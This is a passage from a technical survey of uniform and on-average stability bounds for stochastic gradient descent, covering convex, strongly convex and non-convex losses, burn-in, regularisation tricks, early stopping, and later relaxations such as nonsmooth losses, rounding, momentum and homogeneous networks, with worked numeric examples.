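For a β-smooth loss, η is at most $1 + \alpha\beta$, because the gradients at $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\beta \lVert u - v \rVert$ and, in the worst case, the whole difference pushes the points apart. This happens near a maximum, as with the loss $1 - \cos w$ in the first section.

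Convexity rules this out. The gradients of a convex, β-smooth function satisfy an inequality known as co-coercivity:

$$\langle \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v),\, u - v \rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta} \lVert \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v) \rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the squared distance after a step and applying this inequality gives

$$\lVert G(u) - G(v) \rVert^2 \le \lVert u - v \rVert^2 - \alpha\Big(\frac{2}{\beta} - \alpha\Big) \lVert \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v) \rVert^2 .$$

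So η = 1 as long as $\alpha \le 2/\beta$. The claim is false for larger steps, because on the parabola $\beta w^2/2$ they overshoot the minimum so far that the distance grows.

Strong convexity does better still. This section writes γ for the constant of strong convexity, to keep μ free for weight decay. If $f$ is γ-strongly convex, then $\varphi(w) = f(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ is convex and $(\beta - \gamma)$-smooth, and a step on $f$ is a shrunken step on φ:

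$$G(w) = (1 - \alpha\gamma)\Big[\, w - \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha\gamma} \nabla \varphi(w) \Big].$$

The map in brackets is non-expansive by the convex case whenever $\alpha \le 2/(\beta + \gamma)$, so the whole step has η = $1 - \alpha\gamma$. Hardt and colleagues use this factor in their theorem. But the lemma they cite for it, as printed, gives only $1 - \alpha\gamma/2$, which would double the final bound. The argument through φ proves the factor they use, so their theorem holds.

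### Convex losses

With η = 1 the recursion becomes $\mathbb{E}\, d_{t+1} \le \mathbb{E}\, d_t + 2\alpha_t L/n$. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives the bound for convex, smooth, Lipschitz losses with every $\alpha_t \le 2/\beta$:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t .$$

For $L = 1$, $n$ = 10,000 and $T$ = 100,000 (ten epochs), with a constant step size of 0.01, the step sizes add up to 1,000 and the bound is 0.2. This is informative but weak for a loss between 0 and 1. Halving either the step size or the training time would halve the bound, which is what the paper's title, *Train faster, generalize better*, refers to.

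If SGD shuffles the data instead of drawing examples at random, it uses the replaced example exactly once per epoch. In this example each use adds at most 0.02 to the distance, so after ten epochs the distance is at most 0.2 in every run, not just on average.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose $w$ is a single number, all shared examples have a flat loss, and the replaced example has slope $L$ in one dataset and $-L$ in the other. (Adding a constant to the loss keeps it non-negative.) Each use of the replaced example then moves the runs exactly $2\alpha L$ further apart, no other step brings them closer, and the losses on a test example with slope $L$ differ by exactly $L$ times the distance between the runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, reach the same order with losses that are curved in other directions. They add that more iterations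 do not commonly worsen test performance in practice, so the worst case is probably a poor guide to typical convex problems.

The proof fails if the loss is not smooth. On the loss $|w|$, a step of 0.1 moves the points 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.099 and 0.099, so a step on the same example multiplies the distance between them by 99. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that SGD can be inherently less stable on such losses.

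Rounding has a similar effect, even when the loss is smooth. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies training with parameters restricted to a grid. For a model with one parameter and a grid of spacing $h$, the bound for SGD with a constant step becomes $(2\alpha L + h)LT/n$. A spacing of 0.001 would raise the earlier bound of 0.2 to 0.21. The effect can be much larger for full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over the whole training set at every step. For some losses, its gap is at least of order $hLT/\sqrt{n}$.

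### Strongly convex losses

To keep the parameters in the bounded convex set that a Lipschitz, strongly convex loss requires, Hardt and colleagues project them back onto it after each step. Projection onto a convex set never increases a distance, so it does no harm to the recursion. With a constant step $\alpha \le 1/\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\, d_{t+1} \le (1 - \alpha\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\, d_t + \frac{2\alpha L}{n} .$$

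The contraction removes a fraction $\alpha\gamma$ of the distance at each step, and the replaced example adds $2\alpha L/n$. The two balance at a distance of $2L/(\gamma n)$, which the expected distance can never exceed. Hence

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\gamma n} ,$$

however long training goes on. The step size has cancelled as well. For $L = 1$, $n$ = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 the bound is 0.02. It beats the convex bound whenever γ times the total of the step sizes exceeds 1, so with a total of 1,000 any γ above 0.001 is enough.

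The mean-estimation example from the first section has $L = \gamma = 1$, so the bound is $2/n$. If the replaced example changes from 0 to 1, the expected distance between the runs settles at $1/n$. The bound is twice as large because it allows for opposite gradients of size $L$, whereas the gradients for two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $1/(\gamma n)$, so the upper bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

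With γ = 2λ and $L = \sigma\kappa$, the result also equals twice the last section's deletion bound for kernel methods, where the doubling allows for replacement. The penalty's gradient does not count towards $L$, because it cancels when we compare the two runs' steps at the same point. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument applies only to the exact minimiser, but the same guarantee holds for SGD after any number of steps, even far from the minimum.

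### Non-convex losses and the burn-in

Without convexity, η is $1 + \alpha\beta$ and distances can compound like interest. For a constant step the recursion gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\beta n} \Big[ (1 + \alpha\beta)^T - 1 \Big].$$

With α = 0.01, β = 10, $L = 1$ and $n$ = 10,000, this bound exceeds 1 after 114 steps, about one per cent of the first epoch. It then gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1, for which ε is at most 1 anyway. A better proof could not avoid the exponential growth in general, because Zhang and colleagues construct a smooth non-convex loss on which ε grows exponentially with $T$ when the step size is constant.

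Hardt and colleagues get round this with two ideas. One is to let the steps shrink, with $\alpha_t \le c/t$. Write $q = \beta c$. A distance that exists after step $t$ can then grow by a factor of at most

$$\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \Big(1 + \frac{q}{k}\Big) \le \Big(\frac{T}{t}\Big)^{q}$$

by the end of training. Early differences are by far the most dangerous. Let $q = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $T$ = 100,000. If SGD uses the replaced example at step 10, it can separate the runs by 0.02, and this can grow 10,000-fold to 200. At step 10,000 the separation is at most 0.00002 and can only grow tenfold, to 0.0002.

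The other idea is that SGD probably does not draw the replaced example early. The chance of drawing it within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, under random selection or shuffling, for any $t_0$ up to $n$. The two runs are identical until it is drawn, a stretch that Hardt and colleagues call the burn-in period. They assume a loss between 0 and 1, so if SGD draws the example within the first $t_0$ steps, the final losses differ by at most 1, and this event contributes at most $t_0/n$ to ε.

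If the example has not turned up by step $t_0$, the recursion starts there from zero. Each later step $t$ adds at most $2cL/(tn)$ to the expected distance, and this can grow by $(T/t)^q$. Summing over all steps after $t_0$ and multiplying by $L$ gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)} \Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{q} .$$

A longer burn-in raises the $t_0/n$ term and lowers the other. The best compromise is roughly $t_0 = (2cL^2)^{1/(q+1)}\, T^{q/(q+1)}$, and substituting it yields the theorem:

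$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1 + 1/q}{n - 1}\, (2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\, T^{\frac{q}{q+1}} .$$

Since $q/(q+1)$ is below 1, the bound grows more slowly than $T$. The bound tends to zero as $n$ grows if $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1 + 1/q}$, which allows many epochs when $q$ is small but barely more than one when $q$ is large.

We keep $L = 1$, $n$ = 10,000, $T$ = 100,000 and $c = 0.1$. For β = 10, $q = 1$, the best $t_0$ is about 141 steps, and the bound is about 0.028. Half of the bound is the 1.4 per cent chance that SGD uses the replaced example in those 141 steps. For β = 100, $q = 10$ and the formula gives about 3.3, which is vacuous. The formula puts the best $t_0$ at some 30,000 steps, or three epochs, by which time SGD will almost certainly have used the replaced example. With this β, the bound already reaches 1 after about 26,600 steps.

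The figure of 0.028 looks better than the 0.2 for convex losses, but the step sizes are completely different. The steps $0.1/t$ add up to about 1.2 over the whole of training, against 1,000 for the constant step. As no gradient has norm above 1, the parameters can never end up more than 1.2 from where they started. SGD covers almost half of that length within the burn-in, and the last nine epochs together contribute only 0.23. On equal terms, non-convexity costs a factor of more than a hundred:

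| Loss | Step size | Total of step sizes | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| convex | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| convex | $0.1/t$ | 1.2 | 0.00024 |
| strongly convex, γ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| non-convex, β = 10 | $0.1/t$ | 1.2 | 0.028 |
| non-convex, β = 100 | $0.1/t$ | 1.2 | 3.3 (vacuous) |

The theorem's upper bound may not be tight when step sizes shrink. For small $q$ and more than one epoch, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $T^q/n^{1+q}$, which stays below the upper bound until $T$ approaches $n^{1+1/q}$.

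Burn-in depends on using one example at a time. Full-batch gradient descent uses the replaced example at every step, though with a weight of only $1/n$. For convex losses, the bound is the same. But if full-batch training starts on the boundary between regions that lead to two different minima, a single example can determine which one it reaches, and Hardt and colleagues conclude that it is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses. SGD has usually moved towards one minimum before it first uses the replaced example. In their experiments on the image classifier AlexNet, a substitution drove the parameters much further apart when it came early.

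Burn-in is useful for strongly convex losses as well. A popular schedule is $\alpha_t = 1/(\gamma t)$, but its first steps are too large for the contraction argument. The steps are small enough after the first $\beta/\gamma$, and treating the earlier ones as burn-in gives $\varepsilon \le (2L^2 + \beta)/(\gamma n)$ for a loss between 0 and 1. With β = 10 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.12 in the running example, six times the bound for a constant step.

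### Weight decay, clipping, dropout and averaging

Hardt and colleagues point out that several standard tricks of neural network training improve the constants in these theorems. The case is clearest for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step: $G(w) = (1 - \alpha\mu)w - \alpha\nabla f(w)$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\eta \le (1 - \alpha\mu) + \alpha\beta = 1 + \alpha(\beta - \mu) ,$$

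so β − μ takes the place of β. In the vacuous case above, a decay rate of μ = 90 would bring β − μ down from 100 to 10 and the bound from 3.3 to 0.028. But decay at this rate amounts to adding a penalty of $45\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, which already exceeds 1 at a distance of 0.15 from the origin. Hardly any model could fit its data under such a penalty. A more usual rate, such as 0.0001, leaves β practically unchanged.

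Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Hardt and colleagues treat it as a direct reduction of $L$. This is correct for the distance that the replaced example adds, which falls from $2\alpha L$ to $2\alpha\tau$. But the bounds contain $L^2$, and the other factor of $L$ converts a distance between parameters into a difference in test loss. Clipping the training gradients does not change the loss, so $L^2$ becomes $L\tau$, not $\tau^2$.

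Clipping also affects the steps on shared examples. A clipped gradient is in general not the gradient of any convex function, so the convex argument for η = 1 no longer applies. Take the convex loss $(w_1^2 + 9w_2^2)/2$ with a step size of 0.1 and a clipping threshold of 1. An ordinary step brings the points (9, 1) and (9.3, 1.1) closer, from a distance of 0.316 to 0.270, while a clipped step moves them slightly further apart, to 0.318. Clipping never increases the difference between two gradients, so the larger factor for non-convex losses, $1 + \alpha\beta$, remains valid.

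Later work on clipping is fairly sparse, and *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) still describes the stability of clipped SGD as underexplored. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) avoids expansion factors. The two runs differ only if SGD has drawn the replaced example, which has probability at most $T/n$, and their distance is then at most 2τ times the sum of the step sizes. The resulting bound is on the change in the gradient rather than the loss, and is proportional to $\sqrt{T/n}$ times that sum. Beyond one epoch, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound is no better than one that would hold for two entirely different datasets. For minimax problems, in which some parameters minimise a loss while others maximise it, *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient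 Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) finds that clipping does not change the order of the stability bound.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. Hardt and colleagues model it as a random operation on the gradient that multiplies its expected norm by a factor $s < 1$, and they replace $L$ by $sL$ throughout. As with clipping, only one of the two factors of $L$ should change, so the convex bound is multiplied by $s$, not $s^2$. If each coordinate of the gradient is kept with probability one half, $s$ lies between 0.5 and 0.71, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. The update is still non-expansive on average, provided both runs drop the same coordinates. But the average step is also half as long, so part of the gain in stability comes from slower training.

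Model averaging returns the mean of all the parameter vectors visited during training instead of the last one. For convex losses with a constant step size, the expected distance between the two runs after $t$ steps is at most $2\alpha L t/n$. The expected distance between their averages is at most the mean of these bounds over all $T$ steps, which is $\alpha L(T+1)/n$. This roughly halves the bound, from 0.2 to 0.1 in the running example. Averaging helps because an example that SGD uses near the end of training has almost no influence on the mean.

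### When should training stop?

A bound on ε favours short training and small steps. To get a bound on test loss, Hardt and colleagues add the optimisation error, which is the training loss that SGD reaches minus the lowest training loss possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{lowest training loss}] + \text{optimisation error} + \varepsilon .$$

For convex losses a classical argument of Nemirovski and Yudin bounds the optimisation error. Let $w_\star$ be the parameters with the lowest training loss and $r$ the distance from $w_0$ to $w_\star$. Expanding the square and using convexity shows that, on average over the choice of example,

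$$\lVert w_{t+1} - w_\star \rVert^2 \le \lVert w_t - w_\star \rVert^2 - 2\alpha \big[ R_S(w_t) - R_S(w_\star) \big] + \alpha^2 L^2 .$$

Summing over $T$ steps and dividing by $2\alpha T$ bounds the average excess training loss by $r^2/(2\alpha T) + \alpha L^2/2$. By convexity the averaged model does at least as well. With the stability bound for averaging, the total cost above the lowest training loss is at most about

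$$\frac{r^2}{2\alpha T} + \frac{\alpha L^2}{2} + \frac{\alpha T L^2}{n} .$$

The optimisation term falls with $T$ and the stability term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping time

$$T = \frac{r}{\alpha L} \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} .$$

For $L = 1$, $n$ = 10,000, α = 0.01 and a starting distance of $r = 10$, this is about 70,700 steps, or seven epochs:

| Steps | Optimisation error | Stability | Sum |
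|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.515 |
| 70,700 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.146 |
| 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The minimum is flat, so stopping somewhat late does little harm. Nobody knows $r$ in advance, so the formula is hard to apply directly, and in practice a held-out set is a better guide to when to stop.

What the formula really limits is the product $\alpha T$, the total of the step sizes. If the step size can be tuned to the number of steps, longer training does no harm. The best choice gives a total cost of

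$$\frac{rL}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{n + 2T}{T}} ,$$

which is $\sqrt{3}\, rL/\sqrt{n}$ for one epoch and falls towards $\sqrt{2}\, rL/\sqrt{n}$ as $T$ grows. The classical guarantee for a single pass is slightly better, at $rL/\sqrt{n}$, but it is measured from the lowest possible population risk. The lowest training loss is never larger on average, because the parameters with the lowest population risk are themselves one candidate for fitting the sample. For a flexible model it can be much smaller, and the bound for several epochs may then be the better of the two.

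Strongly convex problems do not need early stopping, because their stability bound does not grow with $T$. Meng, Wang and colleagues, in *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability*, study training with a regularisation penalty and bound how far the test loss exceeds the best achievable by a term of order $1/n$ plus the convergence error. The convergence error shrinks during training, so more training can only improve the bound. The bound leaves out the bias that the penalty introduces, which training does not remove.

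For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues give no such trade-off because they have no bound on SGD's training loss. Their theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap if SGD fits the data under a schedule like $0.1/t$. The stability argument does not show whether a network can fit the data while its parameters stay within 1.2 of their starting point.

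## Which assumptions of the first proof have later proofs removed?

The bounds in the last section cover the worst possible data. They need a loss with bounded, smoothly changing gradients, and either convexity or rapidly shrinking steps. Later proofs have relaxed each of these conditions, though convexity has been the hardest to remove. They usually relax only one or two conditions at a time, and the result is a slower rate, a longer training run or a weaker kind of guarantee.

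### Typical data instead of the worst case

Uniform stability takes the worst pair of neighbouring datasets and the worst test point, but the swap argument needs only an average. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore bound the on-average stability of SGD. This is the largest value, over positions $i$, of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ f(A(S); z) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z) \big],$$

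where $z$ is a fresh example that takes the place of $z_i$ in $S^{(i)}$, and the expectation is over the sample, $z$ and the algorithm's randomness. It still bounds the expected gap, and unlike ε it can depend on the data distribution and the starting point $w_0$.

Suppose SGD makes a single pass through shuffled data, with a Lipschitz and smooth loss, and compare two runs whose datasets differ in one example. When SGD reaches that example at step $t$, the difference adds at most $2\alpha_t L$ to the distance between the runs, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The average increase is at most $\alpha_t$ times the sum of the expected gradient norms on the original example and its replacement. Because SGD has not used either example before, $w_t$ doesn't depend on them, and each expected norm is at most $\|\nabla R(w_t)\| + \sigma$. Here $R$ is the population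 risk and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient across examples.

The gradient of the risk cannot stay large for long, because following it lowers the risk. Apart from noise, a step with $\alpha_t \le 1/\beta$ lowers the risk by at least $\alpha_t \lVert \nabla R(w_t) \rVert^2/2$, and the total fall cannot exceed $R(w_0) - R_\star$, where $R_\star$ is the lowest possible risk. For convex losses with steps $\alpha_t = c/\sqrt{t}$, this leads to an on-average stability of order

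$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(R(w_0) - R_\star)}\; T^{1/4}}{n} + \frac{c\,\sigma \sqrt{T}}{n} .$$

The worst-case bound for the same steps is of order $c\sqrt{T}/n$, so a good starting point helps only if the gradient noise is small. In the extreme case where the starting point has zero risk, every gradient is zero, so the parameters never change and training is perfectly stable.

For non-convex losses with steps $c/t$, the curvature at the starting point matters too. The worst-case bound depends on $q = \beta c$, where β is the largest curvature anywhere. If SGD stays close to where it started, only the curvature there should count. Kuzborskij and Lampert accordingly replace β with a quantity $\beta_0$ which, up to logarithmic factors, is the smaller of β and

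$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla^2 f(w_0; z) \rVert + \rho\big( c\sigma + \sqrt{c\,(R(w_0) - R_\star)} \big).$$

The first term is the average curvature at the starting point. The second allows for the curvature to change, at a rate of at most ρ, as SGD moves away from that point. The bound also has $T$ times the expected final risk in place of $T$. In a one-epoch version of the running example ($L = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $n = T$ = 10,000), reducing the curvature from 100 to 10 would lower the bound from 0.41 to 0.009. A final risk of 0.1 would lower it further, to 0.003.

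The theorem does not cover this example, because as printed it also requires $c \le 1/(16\beta^2 \ln^2 T)$. With c this small, the distance between the runs hardly grows anyway. For β = 1 and 10,000 steps, the total growth factor $T^{\beta c}$ is below 1.01, and for larger β it is even closer to 1. The curvature result is therefore a qualitative guide at best.

The same problem affects their experiment, which compared the two formulas on a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST digits. The data-dependent formula gave values about a tenth of those from the worst-case formula, and smaller still when training started from a partly trained network. But they set $c$ to 0.001 and estimated β at about 1,692, so $c$ exceeded even the theorem's milder limit of $1/\beta$, or about 0.0006.

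The convex result gives a stronger reason to expect stability from a pretrained starting point. A model that already does well on the end task has small end-task gradients, so no single example can move it far. The argument treats $w_0$ as fixed before the end-task sample is drawn, so pretraining must not have used that sample. Kuzborskij and Lampert also show how to choose among $K$ pretrained models. For convex losses, the best choice is the one with the lowest loss on the end-task sample, and choosing adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log K / n}$, which is about 0.02 for 100 models and 10,000 examples. For non-convex losses, their rule also favours low curvature.

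Fine-tuning usually fits this picture less well, because it puts a new, randomly initialised output layer on top of the pretrained network. The network's first predictions on the end task are then no better than chance, so $R(w_0)$ is high however good the pretrained features are.

### Unbounded gradients

Some losses have no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. For example, the gradient of a linear model's squared error grows in proportion to the error, so no finite $L$ bounds it. For deep networks, $L$ may be finite but very large. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) replaces $L$ with the training loss.

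Their main tool is the self-bounding property of smooth losses. If $f$ is β-smooth, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lowers it by at least $\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2/(2\beta)$. A non-negative loss cannot fall by more than its current value, so

$$\lVert \nabla f(w; z) \rVert^2 \le 2\beta f(w; z).$$

An example that the model already fits well therefore has a small gradient, and swapping it for another such example has little effect.

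To use this, Lei and Ying measure stability by the root-mean-square distance between models, which they call on-average model stability:

$$\bar d^{\,2} = \mathbb{E}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert A(S) - A(S^{(i)}) \rVert^2 .$$

The self-bounding property then replaces $L$ in both of the places where the original proof used it. In the growth recursion, it limits how far the replaced example can push the runs apart. For convex losses with steps of at most $2/\beta$, the result is

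$$\bar d^{\,2} \le \frac{8 e \beta}{n} \Big(1 + \frac{T}{n}\Big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2\; \mathbb{E}\, R_S(w_t).$$

The other place is the conversion from a distance between models to a difference in loss. By smoothness, moving a distance $d$ from $A(S)$ raises the loss on $z_i$ by at most $\lVert \nabla f(A(S); z_i) \rVert\, d + \beta d^2/2$. Bounding this gradient in the same way and averaging gives

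$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \sqrt{2\beta\, \mathbb{E}\, R_S(A(S))}\;\, \bar d + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \bar d^{\,2} .$$

In the running convex example, with $n$ = 10,000, $T$ = 100,000, a constant step of 0.01 and β = 1, if the training loss stays near one value throughout, the bound on the gap is about 0.81 times that value. The worst-case bound for $L = 1$ was 0.2, so the new bound is smaller if the loss is below about 0.25. At a loss of 0.01, the new bound is 0.008. The sum in the bound runs over the whole of training, so a model that fits its data slowly gets a worse bound than one that fits it quickly, even if both end at the same training loss.

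This also improves the rate for test loss. Lei and Ying show that after a number of steps proportional to $n$, the test loss exceeds $R_\star$ by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, and at most order $1/n$ if $R_\star = 0$. With the same optimisation analysis, the uniform-stability bound gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ at best, even if $R_\star = 0$.

The guarantee is an average over training sets, so the high-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms do not follow from it. It also relies on convexity, without which the squared distance can again grow by a factor of $(1 + \alpha_t\beta)^2$ per step. Lei and Ying show that it is enough for the average training loss to be convex, even if the losses on single examples are not, as in some methods that train a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. But their proof for this case needs the Lipschitz assumption again, and the bound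 on the distance gains a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the squared step sizes have a bounded sum.

### Losses with corners

The hinge loss of support vector machines has a corner where its slope jumps, so a step on a shared example can push two nearby models apart, as the earlier example with $|w|$ showed. Bassily and colleagues worked out how far apart such steps can push the models in total.

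Convexity still guarantees that $\langle \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v), u - v \rangle \ge 0$, where any slope between the two sides will do at a corner. Expanding the square, a shared step from distance $d$ therefore leads to a squared distance of at most

$$d^2 + \alpha^2 \lVert \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v) \rVert^2 \le d^2 + 4\alpha^2 L^2 .$$

Each step adds at most $4\alpha^2L^2$ to the squared distance, so after $T$ shared steps the distance is of order $\alpha L\sqrt{T}$, not $\alpha L T$. Including the steps on the replaced example, their proof gives

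$$\varepsilon \le 2L^2 \alpha \sqrt{T} + \frac{4 L^2 \alpha T}{n} .$$

The first term does not shrink as $n$ grows, and in the running example it is 6.3, which makes the bound vacuous. The second term is twice the bound for smooth losses.

A sharper proof can reduce the first term only during the first epoch. Bassily and colleagues construct a matching lower bound from a loss that is the maximum of many linear functions, to which the one differing example adds a slight drift. This drift makes each SGD step perpendicular to the current position, so SGD ends about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ from the origin. The construction needs at least as many parameters as the smaller of $T$ and $1/\alpha^2$, which is 10,000 when $\alpha = 0.01$ and $T$ is at least that large.

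The remedy is to take many more, much smaller steps. With 10,000 examples, the bound for a single epoch with α = 0.01 is 2.04. A hundred million steps of size 0.000001 add up to the same total length but lower the bound to 0.06. About $n^2$ steps give the optimal rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the test loss, and Bassily and colleagues show that their bound cannot yield this rate with fewer steps.

Losses can also be partly smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant times $\lVert u - v \rVert^a$ between parameter vectors $u$ and $v$. Ordinary smoothness is the case $a = 1$, and $a = 0$ allows corners. Lei and Ying obtain the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate with on the order of $n$ steps whenever $a \ge 1/2$. For smaller $a$ they need on the order of $n^{(2-a)/(1+a)}$ steps, which rises to $n^2$ at $a = 0$.

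### Rounded parameters

Computers store parameters with limited precision. For a model with one parameter, rounding adds only a little to the usual bound. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* shows that two parameters are enough to change the rate. When SGD rounds each coordinate of each update to the nearest grid point, the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon \le \min\Big\{1, \frac{T}{n}\Big\}\; 8\alpha L^2 T ,$$

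which is of order $T^2/n$ during the first epoch. The proof uses only the Lipschitz property and the fact that the runs are identical until SGD draws the replaced example. A lower bound of the same order holds when the grid is about as coarse as the steps, even for a smooth convex loss. On such a grid, convexity and smoothness may not help at all.

Rounding affects full-batch gradient descent more severely. If the average gradient lies close to a rounding threshold, changing a single example can move every update across it, and the two runs then separate by one grid spacing $h$ at each step. This makes ε at least of order $hLT$ for any $n$. Yet when the data have only two possible values, the expected generalisation gap is at most $2\alpha L^2 T/\sqrt{n}$. With enough data the gap vanishes but ε does not, so uniform stability cannot explain why this method generalises.

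Stochastic rounding avoids the threshold problem by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. But it adds a dependence on the number of parameters $p$ that the original bounds do not have. On some convex problems with a coarse grid, even one step produces a gap proportional to $p^{1/4}/n$, and $p^{1/4}$ is about 32 for a million parameters. All of this assumes that the computer calculates gradients exactly. The analysis also does not cover keeping a high-precision copy of the parameters, as low-precision training often does.

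### Momentum

Most practical training adds momentum to SGD, so that each step also follows a fading sum of past gradients. In Polyak's version, with momentum parameter θ between 0 and 1,

$$m_t = \theta\, m_{t-1} + \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t}), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, m_t .$$

Earlier results were discouraging. Attia and Koren had constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of full-batch training with Nesterov's version of momentum worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, reach a much milder conclusion for SGD with constant θ. For convex, smooth losses they prove

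$$\bar d^{\,2} \le \Big( \frac{2(1+\theta)^2}{(1-\theta)^3} + \frac{T}{(1-\theta)^2\, n} \Big) \frac{8 e \beta \alpha^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\, R_S(w_t),$$

with no Lipschitz assumption. The two results are compatible, because Attia and Koren measured the worst case and let the momentum increase towards 1 during training.

Compared with plain SGD, momentum increases the bound on $\bar d$ by a factor of at most order $(1-\theta)^{-3/2}$, or about 32 at the common setting θ = 0.9. Using the same α for both methods exaggerates the effect of momentum, because under a constant gradient its effective step size grows to $\alpha/(1-\theta)$, ten times that of plain SGD. If α is reduced tenfold and the training losses are the same, the factor is 2.6 after ten epochs and approaches 1 as the number of epochs grows.

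The theorem severely restricts the step size α, which can be at most about $0.0025/\beta$ at θ = 0.9. Lei and colleagues recover the same rates for test loss as plain SGD with a suitable α and at least about $n/(1-\theta)$ steps. The proof still assumes convexity.

### Longer steps for non-convex networks

For non-convex losses, the original theorem requires steps that shrink like $1/t$, which is too fast for practical training. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) allows steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ for some homogeneous networks. A network is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k^H$. A network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and no bias terms is $H$-homogeneous, with $H$ equal to its number of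 layers. Normalising the weights of a layer removes that layer from the count, so even a deep network can have $H = 3$.

When such a network classifies inputs by the sign of its output, only the direction $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$ of the weights matters. A step of size $\alpha_t$ on the weights amounts to an effective step of

$$\tilde\alpha_t = \alpha_t \lVert w_t \rVert^{H-2}$$

on the direction. Ma and colleagues use the loss $\max\{0, -y\,\Phi(w; x)\}$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. Lowering this loss tends to shrink the weights, and noisy labels keep the training loss from reaching zero, so the shrinking continues. For $H = 3$ the norm falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ on the weights are then steps of order $1/t$ on the direction, and the burn-in argument works as before. The resulting bound on the gap, measured at $v$, is of order

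$$\frac{T^{m/(m+1)}}{n}, \qquad m = \frac{4C}{\ell_{\min}} \Big( \ell_{\max} + \frac{\beta}{H} \Big),$$

where $C \ge 1$ depends on the schedule, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest possible population loss for weights of norm 1, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any example for such weights.

This allows several epochs, but not many. For smooth losses, the bound vanishes as $n$ grows only if $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1+1/m}$, so the number of epochs, $T/n$, must grow more slowly than $n^{1/m}$. Since $\ell_{\max}$ is at least $\ell_{\min}$, $m$ is always above 4, and with 10,000 examples $n^{1/m}$ is below 10. If $\ell_{\min}$ is a tenth of $\ell_{\max}$, $m$ exceeds 40 and $n^{1/m}$ is below 1.26, so training can last little more than one epoch. ReLU losses are not smooth, and for them the theorem also requires the gradient to be very close to that of some smooth function. A second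 theorem drops the Lipschitz assumption by adapting Lei and Ying's on-average model stability.

The theorem does not cover every $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule either. It proves that suitable schedules exist, and these adjust the step size to the current norm of the weights. In an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, step sizes proportional to $1/(t \lVert w_t \rVert)$ reached about the same training accuracy as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and both did better than $1/t$.

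The table leaves out constants, and "excess test loss" means test loss minus $R_\star$.

| Assumption relaxed | Method | Rate | Remaining restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case data | on-average stability | $\sqrt{R(w_0) - R_\star}\; T^{1/4}/n + \sigma\sqrt{T}/n$ for convex losses with steps $c/\sqrt{t}$ | one epoch; Lipschitz and smooth loss |
| bounded gradients | on-average model stability, self-bounding | excess test loss $1/\sqrt{n}$, or $1/n$ if $R_\star = 0$ | convex and smooth loss; holds on average over training sets |
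| smoothness | bound on the squared distance | $\alpha\sqrt{T} + \alpha T/n$ | convex and Lipschitz loss; about $n^2$ steps for the best rate |
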